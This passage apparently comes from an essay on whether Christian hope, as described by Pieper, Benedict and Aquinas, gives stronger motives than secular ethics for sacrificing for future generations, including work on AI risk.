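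Wygnański thinks that secular people lack the motive to make sacrifices for future generations. They once trusted in progress as their ancestors had trusted in providence, but many no longer believe that progress is inevitable. That leaves them with a view he calls optimistic nihilism, which holds that the universe has no purpose, people may choose their own, and anyone who helps others earns "bonus points". He thinks hardly anyone will give up much for that, and that secular ethics also struggles to justify the sacrifice. Utilitarians face a future so vast that it paralyses them, and people who believe in duties have to explain how someone who doesn't exist yet can have rights. Christians, by contrast, can think of future believers as family.

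But optimistic nihilism is only one secular view. Scheffler, who expects no afterlife, argued that the survival of strangers matters to people more than they realise. Most of the philosophers who developed longtermism are secular too, and some of them give away much of their income. Wygnański offers no evidence that Christians do more. In his own example, a bad smell was enough to make Parliament act, which suggests that faith may not be necessary. Hubinger's warning is about the next ten years, so selfish people also have a motive to act on it.

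Wygnański's argument is stronger when the benefits are centuries away. Benedict says that a hope that doesn't concern me personally is not a real hope, and Pieper thought that working for a society one will never see is an empty consolation. If they are right, this is a problem for secular longtermists, but not for a Christian who works for the people of the year 3000, because she expects to meet some of them in the life to come.

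### Hope that no evidence can shake

Pieper argues in his lecture that our deepest hope can never be disappointed. He draws on Herbert Plügge, a doctor in Heidelberg who studied people who had just learned they were incurably ill. Plügge found that when their ordinary hopes of recovery failed, a different hope could appear, for what they themselves might become rather than for anything they could have. Pieper adds that nobody can say while still alive that this hope has failed, because the time for its fulfilment lasts as long as life does. A person can only despair by giving it up.

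A critic could object that if no evidence counts against this hope, it can't guide any decision. A Christian would have the same hope whether the risk from AI was 1% or 99%, and whether or not a safety plan was working.

The objection is largely right, but it matters less than it seems. Christians can make decisions as everyone else does, by judging what is likely and what would help. They should give up a particular hope, such as that a certain treaty will pass, when the evidence makes it too unlikely, just as Aquinas's doctor may despair of his patient. Hope in God gives them a reason to look for another way to help. It doesn't help them choose which safety project to fund, and a Christian who lowers her estimate of the risk because of it has mistaken it for optimism.

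Critics also say that hope of heaven makes people passive. Marx called religion the opium of the people. Benedict quotes a description of a believer so happy in his own salvation that he walks through battlefields with a rose in his hand. He replies that Christian hope is always hope for others as well, but he concedes that modern Christianity has largely confined itself to the individual's salvation. Moltmann would add that hope that leaves people content with the world is not the hope of the New Testament. Aquinas thought that losing hope draws people away from good works.

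These replies describe how hope ought to affect people, but it may not always affect them that way. The survey evidence on passivity is mixed, and none of the questions measured hope. Being sure that God will stop a dangerous AI gives a person some excuse to leave the work to God, but trusting God to raise the dead if nobody stops it does not.
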